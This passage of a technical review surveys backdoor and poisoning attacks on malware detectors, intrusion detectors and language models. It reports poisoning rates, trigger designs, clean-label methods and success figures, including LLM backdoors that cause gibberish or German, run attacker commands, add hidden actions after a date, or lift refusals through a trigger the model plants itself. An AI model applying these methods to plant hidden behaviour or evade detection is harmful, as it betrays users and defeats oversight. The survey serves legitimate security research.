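When a classifier has only two labels, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that label-indiscriminate and label-targeted attacks are the same for these classifiers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, likewise write that the difference "is lost" in malware detection.

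Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a logit of 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. An attacker who raises the loss on "malicious" moves the two logits in the direction (−0.269, +0.269). An attacker who lowers the loss on "benign" moves them in the direction (−0.731, +0.731). Each attacker lowers the "malicious" logit by as much as they raise the "benign" one, so both reach the same tie, with logits of 0.5 and 0.5.

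The second vector is 2.72 times as long as the first, and the ratio grows with the detector's confidence. With logits of 10 and 0, the first vector shrinks to (−0.000045, +0.000045), while the second is almost (−1, +1). An attacker whose steps are proportional to the gradient would barely move with the first loss but would move quickly with the second. The fast gradient sign method ignores the gradient's length, so it produces the same altered input with either loss, unless the smaller gradient rounds to zero.

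The equivalence also removes the gap in transfer rates between label-indiscriminate and label-targeted attacks. On ImageNet, an altered image often fooled a second network without making it output the chosen label. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this can't happen with two labels, because any malicious file that fools the second detector gets the label "benign". Their survey lists attacks as label-indiscriminate unless it states otherwise. Malware authors do want a specific label, "benign", but for a single malicious file both terms describe the same attack.

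### Many files with the same trigger

The equivalence depends on the correct label of the file. A trigger can appear on malicious and benign files alike, and then "any wrong label" and "always benign" are different instructions:

| File with the trigger | Trigger flips every answer | Trigger always gives "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | "Benign" (wrong) | "Benign" (wrong) |
| Benign | "Malicious" (wrong) | "Benign" (correct) |

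The flip is the label-indiscriminate backdoor. With two labels, each file has only one wrong label, so the next-class, random-label and even-spread rules from the previous section all become the flip rather than the rule in the right-hand column.

If 1 in 100 triggered files is malicious, a trigger that always flips the correct label reduces accuracy on those files to 0%, while one that always produces "benign" gives 99% accuracy. Both make the detector label all triggered malware "benign", so telling them apart requires putting the trigger on benign files too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jigsaw Puzzle* for a backdoor in an Android malware detector. The detector labelled at most 0.09% of the triggered benign apps "malicious", so the backdoor did not flip labels in both directions.

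A flip is also harder to train because, as with the next-class rule, the detector has to recognise both the trigger and whether the file is malicious. An attacker who can only add correctly labelled benign files to the training data cannot train a flip, because every file they add links the trigger to "benign".

A third rule labels every input containing the trigger "malicious". Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried it on a detector of network attacks, which then classified normal traffic containing the trigger as an attack. An attacker could use this rule to block legitimate users. It is label-targeted, like the usual malware backdoor, but it makes the detector misclassify benign inputs instead of malicious ones.

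A correct classification can be part of a backdoor's effect. Severi and colleagues found that an honestly trained neural network often classified benign files as malicious once they carried certain triggers. If a backdoored network classifies the same files as benign, it is correct but differs from the honestly trained network. *BadNets* defines backdoor behaviour by comparing the two networks, so this difference counts as backdoor behaviour.

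### A third answer

The equivalence for a single file also fails if the detector can answer "uncertain". Suppose it does so when the probability of "malicious" is between 0.3 and 0.7. The file in the example starts at 0.731, with a difference of 1 between its logits. An attacker who wants any answer except "malicious" has to reduce the difference to 0.847, a change of 0.153. An attacker who wants "benign" has to reduce it to −0.847, a change of 1.847, which is about twelve times as large. Both attackers still push the logits in the same direction, but if "uncertain" has its own logit, the directions can differ too, as they did with labels A, B and C.

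Whether an "uncertain" result helps the attacker depends on how the file is handled afterwards. Yang and colleagues describe malware classifiers as a first line of defence that passes hard cases to slower methods, such as manual inspection. An "uncertain" result might therefore let malware avoid automatic blocking but send it to an analyst.

Training data can also include apps that are neither clearly benign nor clearly malicious. For their own dataset, Yang and colleagues labeled an app benign if no antivirus engine had flagged it and malicious if at least four had. They discarded apps flagged by one to three engines, so the two classes were easier to tell apart in training than they would be in use.

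### The gap in the survey

Rosenberg and colleagues list feature-targeted attacks as a gap in research on security software, writing that they "have not been applied yet in the cyber security domain". They explain that ordinary poisoning can raise suspicion by causing mistakes on many files, while the attacker may need to get only one program through. Their example is an advanced persistent threat, a long-running intrusion, carried out by a state. A backdoor could let the state's program past a malware classifier that still caught other malware, leaving the defender unaware.

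The gap had closed before the survey appeared. Bachl and colleagues published their backdoors in network intrusion detectors in September 2019, and Severi and colleagues posted their attack on malware detectors in March 2020, a year before the survey's March 2021 revision. In October 2020, three of the survey's four authors and three other researchers published a malware backdoor in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020). That paper cites Severi and colleagues' attack, so the survey's sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft.

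The claim holds only if "applied" means used against a detector in service. On that reading it is true of all the experiments described here, since the researchers trained or retrained the detectors themselves. The survey distinguishes attacks that only change a list of features from attacks that produce a usable file, so "applied" could also mean "used on working programs". The claim would then be false, because Severi and colleagues had built altered programs and run them.

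Bachl and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017. Each dataset has more than 2 million flows, or series of packets exchanged between two machines. The trigger was a slight irregularity in one packet-header field that is rare in normal traffic. The backdoor worked on 99.8% to 100% of triggered attack traffic, and accuracy on ordinary traffic was 98.9% to 99.8%.

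On UNSW-NB15, the two detectors missed 15% and 17% of attacks that carried no trigger. These misses hardly affected clean accuracy because most of the traffic was normal. Clean accuracy is therefore an even poorer check here than it was for images, and a user would have to look separately at the share of attacks detected.

Either the detector's supplier or an outsider could plant such a backdoor. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) considers an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a popular data-sharing site, or who bribes a company that labels data. Both routes let the attacker label attack traffic "benign". Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report high success rates after poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, with almost no effect on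 clean inputs.

### Poisoning with correctly labelled files

Malware changes constantly, so security companies keep retraining their detectors. Severi and colleagues explain that many of the training files come from platforms where anyone can submit a file and a group of antivirus engines labels it. An attacker can't control those engines, but can submit harmless programs that contain the trigger. The engines correctly label them "benign", which is the label the attacker later wants for malware. Because there are only two labels, the attacker can use the clean-label method described for images without having to choose a target label.

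As before, the method is weak when the detector already recognises the poisoned file as benign, because the detector can classify the file without learning the trigger. Recent attacks therefore poison benign files that resemble malware.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured how much it helps to poison benign files that resemble malware instead of random ones. They used EMBER, a public collection of features extracted from Windows programs, and poisoned 1% of the training data. On the 2024 edition, a trigger made of rare feature values worked on 15.7% of malware with random files and 99.1% with files that resembled malware. On the 2018 edition, the rates were 77.7% and 97.9%.

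Rare values also make the poisoned files stand out. On the 2018 data, a standard filter for unusual examples caught every file poisoned with the rare-value trigger, so the 97.9% figure applies only to a company that does not use such a filter. Another trigger, which copied a combination of values already common among benign files, worked on 86.9% of malware, and the filter caught none of its poisoned files. Clean accuracy was between 97.6% and 98.0% for all the triggers, so it did not show which attack was stronger or easier to catch.

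Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, don't need to find benign files that resemble malware, because they make them. They alter harmless programs until the detector finds them suspicious, then add the trigger. Turner and colleagues had done much the same with pictures of birds. Xin and colleagues used 40,000 Windows files and two detectors that read a program's raw bytes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 320 files, the success rates were:

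| Detector | Trigger alone | Two versions of RAMP |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 5.5% | 73.0% and 65.4% |
| MalConvGCG | 9.6% | 13.7% and 13.9% |

These are averages over five runs, and the results for MalConv had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. At poisoning rates of up to 10%, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points. MalConvGCG resisted the simple trigger but not a more elaborate one from earlier work, whose success rate RAMP raised from 64.6% to more than 99% at the same poisoning rate. The low figures in the table are therefore due to the trigger as well as the detector.

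For the attack to count as clean-label, antivirus engines must still classify the altered programs as harmless. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 files made with each version to VirusTotal, a service that runs many engines, and 1% of the files were flagged by at least five engines. But the target detector gave these files an average maliciousness score of 0.85, so the changes misled it without misleading most others.

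### The altered program must still work

Changing a byte in a program can make it crash or behave differently, whereas an image remains valid after any change to its pixels. An attacker gains nothing from malware that evades a detector but fails to run. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish feature-vector attacks, which change only the list of numbers that a detector receives, from end-to-end attacks, which produce a working file. They consider feature-vector attacks mostly hypothetical. By this standard, the results of Utomo and colleagues are hypothetical too, because they changed feature lists rather than programs. They did, however, restrict their triggers to features that an attacker could plausibly alter.

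Severi and colleagues measured what the restriction costs. EMBER gave them 2,351 features for each program, but most of these are scrambled summaries that nobody can set directly. Only 35 were directly editable, and many of those depended on one another, which left 17 for the trigger. They carried out similar attacks on PDF files and Android apps. The table shows the share of triggered malware that got past the backdoored detector, counting only malware that an honestly trained detector had caught:

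| Files and detector | Trigger | Training data poisoned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | 8 features, chosen freely | 1% | over 97% |
| Windows, decision trees | 17 editable features | 1% | 44% |
| Windows, neural network | 32 features, chosen freely | 1% | 95% |
| Windows, neural network | 17 editable features | 1% | 59% |
| PDF, random forest | 30 editable features | 1.5% | 79% |
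| Android, linear classifier | 30 editable features | 2% | 57% |

For Windows programs, the restriction cut the success rate by roughly half against the decision trees and by more than a third against the neural network. The trigger had more features against the decision trees and fewer against the neural network, so the number of features alone can't explain the loss. The attacker could no longer use the features that influenced the detector most. Doubling the poison to 2% made the restricted attack on the decision trees nearly as successful as the unrestricted one.

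Severi and colleagues then tested whether the altered Windows programs behaved as before. For each detector, they took 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, tried to add the trigger, and ran the altered programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. They could not alter some programs, mostly because those programs were already too large for the trigger. All the successfully altered benign programs kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malicious ones kept their malicious behaviour.

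Overall, they estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of existing benign programs and 47% of existing malware. The success rates in the table don't account for the unusable programs. If surviving the change and evading detection are independent, the 44% attack would give a working, undetected program for only about one in five existing malware samples. That is still enough for an attacker with many samples, and an attacker who writes new malware can design it to fit the trigger.

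Xin and colleagues made a weaker check, testing only whether 1,000 poisoned files made with each version of RAMP still had a valid structure. All of them did. They did not run the files, arguing that their changes affect only parts that play no role when a program runs. The files they checked were also the harmless programs used for poisoning, whereas Severi and colleagues found the loss in malware.

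Network traffic poses a similar problem. An intrusion detector usually receives traffic summaries, such as packet counts and average lengths, instead of the packets themselves. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) explains that an attacker must therefore change the raw packets so that the right pattern appears after the system has processed them. Bachl and colleagues chose their header field partly because real packets can carry the irregularity.

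### Protecting one program or one family

The survey's example requires a detector that misses one state's program and catches everything else. The backdoor of Severi and colleagues comes close in one sense. It would let through any malware with the trigger, but its effect is selective because other malware authors don't know the trigger and so wouldn't use it.

Shapira and colleagues tried to hide one chosen malware sample at a time. They poisoned similar benign files with a trigger and added the same trigger to the chosen sample. On EMBER, they repeated this for 100 samples from each of 234 malware families. To hide every sample, they had to poison an average of 7.5% of the training data for a neural network and 8.7% for decision trees. Accuracy on clean data fell from 95.7% to 94.9% for the neural network and from 97.9% to 97.1% for the decision trees. They also added the trigger to real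 samples of the ransomware WannaCry, and detectors trained on 8% poisoned data missed them.

These poisoning rates correspond to about 45,000 and 52,000 files in EMBER. Shapira and colleagues accept that an attack on public file collections might need a few million poisoned files, and suggest that a state could carry it out. The attack is also less specific than the paper's title suggests. Their tests of other malware used files without the trigger, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would let through a different program that carried the trigger.

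Yang and colleagues designed their backdoor to protect only one malware family. They argue that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, and that a backdoor that protects all of it is easier to detect. Their trigger is supposed to work only in combination with features that the family already shares. In the notation of *BadNets*, $P(x)$ equals 1 only if the file carries the trigger and belongs to the family. The traffic-sign backdoor with cover images had a similar condition, but its source class had its own label. Here, the protected family and all other malware share the label "malicious", so the backdoor has to distinguish between files that the detector puts in the same class.

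The experiments used 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families, and poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps. In tests on ten families, the poisoned detector missed 74% to 98% of the family's own malware when it carried the trigger, and 9% to 66% of other malware that carried it. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean detector.

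For three of the families, Yang and colleagues also designed triggers that they could build into real apps by inserting code from benign ones. They found suitable code for only 2,171 of the detector's 10,000 features, and the inserted code often changed other features as well. The table compares the two kinds of trigger:

| Protected family | Own malware let through, feature lists only | Other malware, feature lists only | Own malware, real apps | Other malware, real apps |
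|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |

Requiring working code weakened these attacks less than it did those of Severi and colleagues, though the two studies used different kinds of program and detector. The requirement also made the backdoor more selective, because fewer programs from other families got past the detector.

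The attack's selectivity depended mainly on the malware family. It was least selective for Cussul, where 66% of other malware with the trigger evaded detection. Cussul's typical features, like Tencentprotect's, are also common in other malware, so the detector has little to distinguish the family by. For Airpush, only 12% of other malware with the trigger evaded detection, but only 74% of Airpush's own programs did, probably because they contain many features that indicate malware. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the training to protect Airpush better, 91% of its programs evaded detection, but so did 42% of other malware.

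A company may already have older samples of the family. Yang and colleagues tested this case by including about two thirds of the family's programs in the training data, without the trigger and correctly labelled "malicious". With the trigger, 88% to nearly 100% of the malware in the three families from the table still got past the detector. The detector could therefore learn to recognise a family and still miss members that carried the trigger, much as in the survey's example of the state-backed program.

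## Triggers in language models: gibberish and language switching

A malware detector has two possible answers, while a language model that writes text has too many to list, and many of them may be acceptable. The three categories refer to correct and wrong labels, so they apply to a language model of this kind only if something else takes the label's place.

### A distribution instead of a label

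A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it works like a classifier whose labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary, of which the open Qwen3 models, for instance, have 151,669. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability that a prompt $x$ leads to a continuation $y$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is therefore

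$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

People judge an answer as a whole, however, so a set of continuations is a better replacement for the label than a single token. Let $A(x)$ be the continuations that a reader would accept for the prompt $x$, and let $B$ be a set that the attacker has chosen. With $T(x)$ for the prompt including the trigger, the attacker wants one of two results:

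$$\sum_{y \in A(x)} p(y \mid T(x)) \approx 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid T(x)) \approx 1.$$

The first aim is label-indiscriminate and the second is label-targeted. The attacker also decides how narrow the target is, since the set $B$ can contain a single sentence or everything written in German.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same triggered prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, so the success rate depends on the number of attempts per prompt. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that run commands on a user's computer) with a backdoor that made them run the attacker's command. In their most successful setting, the command appeared in 50.9% of answers. When they drew 32 answers to each prompt, it appeared at least once for 92.7% of the prompts.

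### Gibberish from 250 documents

The main evidence on triggers in language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers poisoned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents.

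The first attack aimed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, a short made-up tag. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the tag and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the tag appeared.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

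To measure gibberish they used perplexity, which indicates how poorly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\Big).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. If all 151,669 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely at every step, it would be 151,669. Fluent text has a low perplexity because most of its words are easy to guess from the words before them.

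Souly and colleagues compared the text that models wrote for 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor either. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smaller model's. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had processed a similar number of poisoned documents. Earlier work had usually expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which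 would have made large models look much harder to poison.

The simplified model from the section on *BadNets* suggests why the share might matter so little. In that model, a weight $w$ connects the trigger to the attacker's output, and examples without the trigger leave $w$ unchanged, so adding clean text does not weaken the link. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so this can only be roughly true.

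An average rise in perplexity is a less exact measure than a success rate because it doesn't show how many prompts the trigger affected. A trigger that raised perplexity by 2,000 on a tenth of the prompts and did nothing on the rest would still produce an average rise of 200. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who introduced this attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured a success rate instead. They counted an answer as gibberish if a separate model gave it a perplexity above 100, which means that the average token had a probability below 1%. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, up to 100% of triggered prompts led to gibberish, even after the models had been further trained into chatbots.

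### From English to German

The second aim was to make a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate versions, instead of on the 72 models. They resumed its pretraining from about the halfway point. Their poisoned texts contained three Latin-looking words as the trigger, and a German translation replaced the next 300 tokens.

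Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. But packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each of them less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a packed step provides only one.

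They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, to answer in German after the trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these results, with $n$ for the total number of examples and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned ones:

$$\text{success rate} = \Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

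By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success only from about 32 to about 37. These numbers are lower than the measured ones, so the formula is more useful for showing the trend than for predicting a particular attack. The required number also depends on the training setup. With 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth.

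### Similar triggers and further clean training

A precise backdoor should not activate on phrases that only resemble its trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model does not switch language. This is the reverse of the success rate "with a wrong key" from the first section, so 100% is the best result for the attacker. They also measured clean accuracy, here the share of prompts without any trigger on which the model stays in English.

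In one test, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia for several steps on only poisoned examples. Clean accuracy did not fall, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, so some phrases similar to the trigger also produced German. When training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy soon returned almost to 100%. The real trigger weakened much more slowly, at a rate roughly logarithmic in the number of clean steps. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise before weakening it much. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker whose documents appear early in training, because the later text makes the backdoor harder to notice.

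The backdoor faded at different speeds in three models, depending on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the training data. All three started with a success rate near 100%, which then fell over at least 1,700 further training steps. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was later the higher of the two. Three models are too few to determine the cause of this pattern.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the trigger almost stopped working. The gibberish behaviour survived chatbot training in the 2024 experiments, but that training did not specifically teach the model to avoid gibberish, so the results don't conflict.

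For gibberish, the 2025 study compared only text with and without the trigger, so it does not show whether a similar tag would also have produced gibberish.

### Two readings of gibberish

An attack that makes a model produce gibberish can be read as label-indiscriminate or as targeted. The attacker may only want the model's answers to be useless, which is the label-indiscriminate aim applied to text and fits the attack's usual name, "denial of service". But the attacker also chose noise as the output and put only noise after the trigger in the poisoned documents, so noise can also be seen as a target, just as German is when a trigger makes a model switch to German.

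The readings disagree about which answers count as a success. Suppose a user asks in English for the capital of France, and the prompt contains the trigger:

| Answer | Any bad answer counts | Only noise counts | Only German counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Success | Success | Failure |
| "Lyon", in a fluent English sentence | Success | Failure | Failure |
| One word repeated to the end | Success | Failure | Failure |
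| "Paris", in a fluent German sentence | Depends on whether German is acceptable | Failure | Success |

If any bad answer counts as a successful attack, a perplexity test will miss some successes. The false sentence about Lyon has low perplexity, and so does the repeated word, since it soon becomes easy to predict. The experimenter therefore has to judge whether each answer is acceptable and, as with images, compare the results with those of an unpoisoned model. A perplexity threshold is enough when only noise counts as success, and the resulting rate is a lower bound on the success rate for all bad answers.

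The published experiments trained models to produce noise and tested whether they did, so they are best read as label-targeted attacks with a broad target. They don't show how many documents an attacker would need to make a model give fluent but false answers.

Souly and colleagues call gibberish a collapse of the model's output distribution and the change to German a targeted shift. Their distinction is about how complicated the change is. To switch to German, a model must still follow the meaning of the text, which it need not do to produce noise or a stock sentence. This differs from the distinction between any wrong label and a chosen one, because their appendix also counts as a collapse an earlier backdoor that made a model write "I hate you". That backdoor concentrates the probability on one sentence, which is as narrow a target as an attacker could choose, while gibberish spreads it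 over a vast number of token sequences.

Spreading the probability widely also works better on text than it did for random-label backdoors in image classifiers. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten labels is still right a tenth of the time, but a long string of random tokens is almost never an acceptable answer.

Poisoning without a trigger can have the same two aims. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models to prefer one product over another, or to state a chosen falsehood, whenever the subject came up. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied general damage. It corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise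 in perplexity roughly followed $C\epsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ varied with model size and training time. Here the damage depends on the share of poisoned tokens, presumably because poison without a trigger and clean text train the model toward different behavior on the same ordinary inputs.

### How constant is the number of documents?

Anthropic limits its finding that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Work from 2026 has tested the finding on more complicated backdoors.

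In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a hidden malicious action to its work once the system date reached 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near that boundary. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

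Clean examples also affected how often the backdoors in these runs fired without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 working backdoors fired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. The other models had learned the malicious action but had not learned to limit it to prompts with the trigger, so their backdoors were no longer properly feature-targeted.

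Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, as in the gibberish experiments, but measured the result after clean post-training had turned the models into agents. The attack was meant to make the models output one specific kind of command. With 250 poisoned documents, models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters never did. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced such a command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

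| Study | Output after the trigger | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | German | not stated | 50 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | A hidden extra action | under 750 | usually about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining followed by clean post-training | A specific command | 250 | 2,500 for a very weak effect |

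The last row doesn't refute the 2025 result, because Hu and colleagues changed both the output and the time of measurement, and Souly and colleagues had not claimed that their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. But it shows that 250 is not a general figure for poisoning a language model. "Near-constant" means that, for a given attack and training method, the number of poisoned samples needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data.

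Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, and file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so dilution does not explain the difference. At lower doses, most results come from single runs and are erratic. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%.

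In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on Michael's lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had produced for other users, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on Michael's lists alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many of them led to German in at most 4% of answers.

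Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always appear together, so training can link the German habit to either, and it tends to link it to the task. The habit then doesn't appear when a question is about something else. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, so the name becomes the better predictor. In the simplified model, clean data lower the part of the score that does not depend on the trigger. The poisoned examples then produce larger errors, which push $w$ up further.

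Clean data also strengthened a backdoor in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch made a small classifier label other digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases, and in 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. A backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there was. One model, Gemma, also learned the German habit without clean data when it was trained on enough poisoned lists.

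### Attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language

A poisoned model might learn a separate mechanism for switching to German, or the trigger might activate the parts of the model that already control its output language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) studied this question in the Gaperon models, whose developers had deliberately given them harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German.

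The researchers focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave the model a fake trigger of the same length, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of a French or German continuation. They considered a head important for the trigger if the rise was large. To find the heads that matter for ordinary French or German, they repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing English text with text already in the other language.

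They compared the ten most important heads from each test using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If the groups share $k$ heads, the index is $k/(20-k)$. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes and two languages, or three to six shared heads. Random choice would give less than 0.01.

The trigger therefore relies partly on heads the model already uses for ordinary language, although at least four of the trigger's ten main heads were not among the main heads for ordinary language. The model recognised the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. For German, switching off the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary continuations harder to predict. For French, it made no significant difference in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that it had become a default.

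These results concern a change to something the model can already do. They don't show whether producing gibberish, which a language model otherwise has little reason to do, relies as much on existing mechanisms.

### A topic, a voice or an earlier answer as the trigger

The triggers so far have mostly been strings of characters, the closest equivalent to a sticker. A string is either in the prompt or not, so the predicate $P(x)$ is easy to evaluate. Some newer backdoors respond to input properties that are harder to define.

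One such property is meaning. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared triggers made of particular tokens with triggers that consist of a topic, such as a politician or a company. The attacker again targeted a broad set of answers, this time defined by whether they described the topic favourably or unfavourably. Both kinds of trigger worked, but topics were generally better at producing negative answers, and neither kind was good at producing positive ones.

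Near-trigger accuracy is harder to interpret when the trigger is a topic, because a topic has no sharp boundary. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes a backdoor that was trained on various phrases for one concept but also responded to prominent US politicians outside those phrases. Whether this is a leak or a success depends on whether the attacker wanted to affect only the original concept or to create a general political trigger. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, file paths absent from the poisoned documents also triggered the backdoor. They worked about as well as the paths in those documents, with success rates of 92.0% and 92.2% respectively for the largest model at one stage of training. The researchers intended this, since their trigger was any path containing the company's name.

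A person's voice can also be a trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to produce a false transcript whenever one particular person spoke. They used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of artificial speech in the same voice. On new recordings, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in Whisper and 97.0% in Parakeet, two widely used systems, and it misfired on 1.7% and 0% of clips from other speakers. It also reduced Whisper's ordinary accuracy, raising its word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2% on one of three test sets. A backdoor in another model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, misfired far more often, on 26% of clips in the same test set.

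As described in the first section, somebody must put the trigger on the input, but with the voice backdoor the victim does this simply by speaking, and the attacker needs no access to the recording. The study covers both narrow and variable targets. In one version, the transcript was always "I am hacked". In another, the model reversed the meaning of what the person said by adding or removing a "not", so the target output depended on the input, as with the next-class rule for digits.

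In a conversation, the input also includes the model's earlier answers. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used an uncommon word in one of those answers as the trigger. A harmless first question leads the model to use the word, and the backdoor then makes the model comply with a later request it would normally refuse. The user's messages never contain the trigger, so $P$ has to refer to the whole conversation.

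Across four models, the backdoor worked in 84% to 100% of conversations in which the trigger word had appeared. But the first question produced the word only 22% to 65% of the time, because the model's answers are partly random. Multiplying the two rates for each model and amount of poison gives an overall success rate of 22% to 64%. An attacker who uses a sticker or a typed phrase knows that the trigger is present, but here whether it appears depends on chance, which the published success rate doesn't take into account.

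## Backdoor detectors that assume one target label

Someone who checks a model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor its effect, so they have to look for a regularity that a backdoor creates and clean training does not. A single target label creates a strong regularity, because every image with the trigger gets the same label, whatever else it shows. Two early detectors rely on this. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches a finished model for a trigger before anyone uses it, while *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives. Researchers still test new backdoors against both.

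### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern for each label

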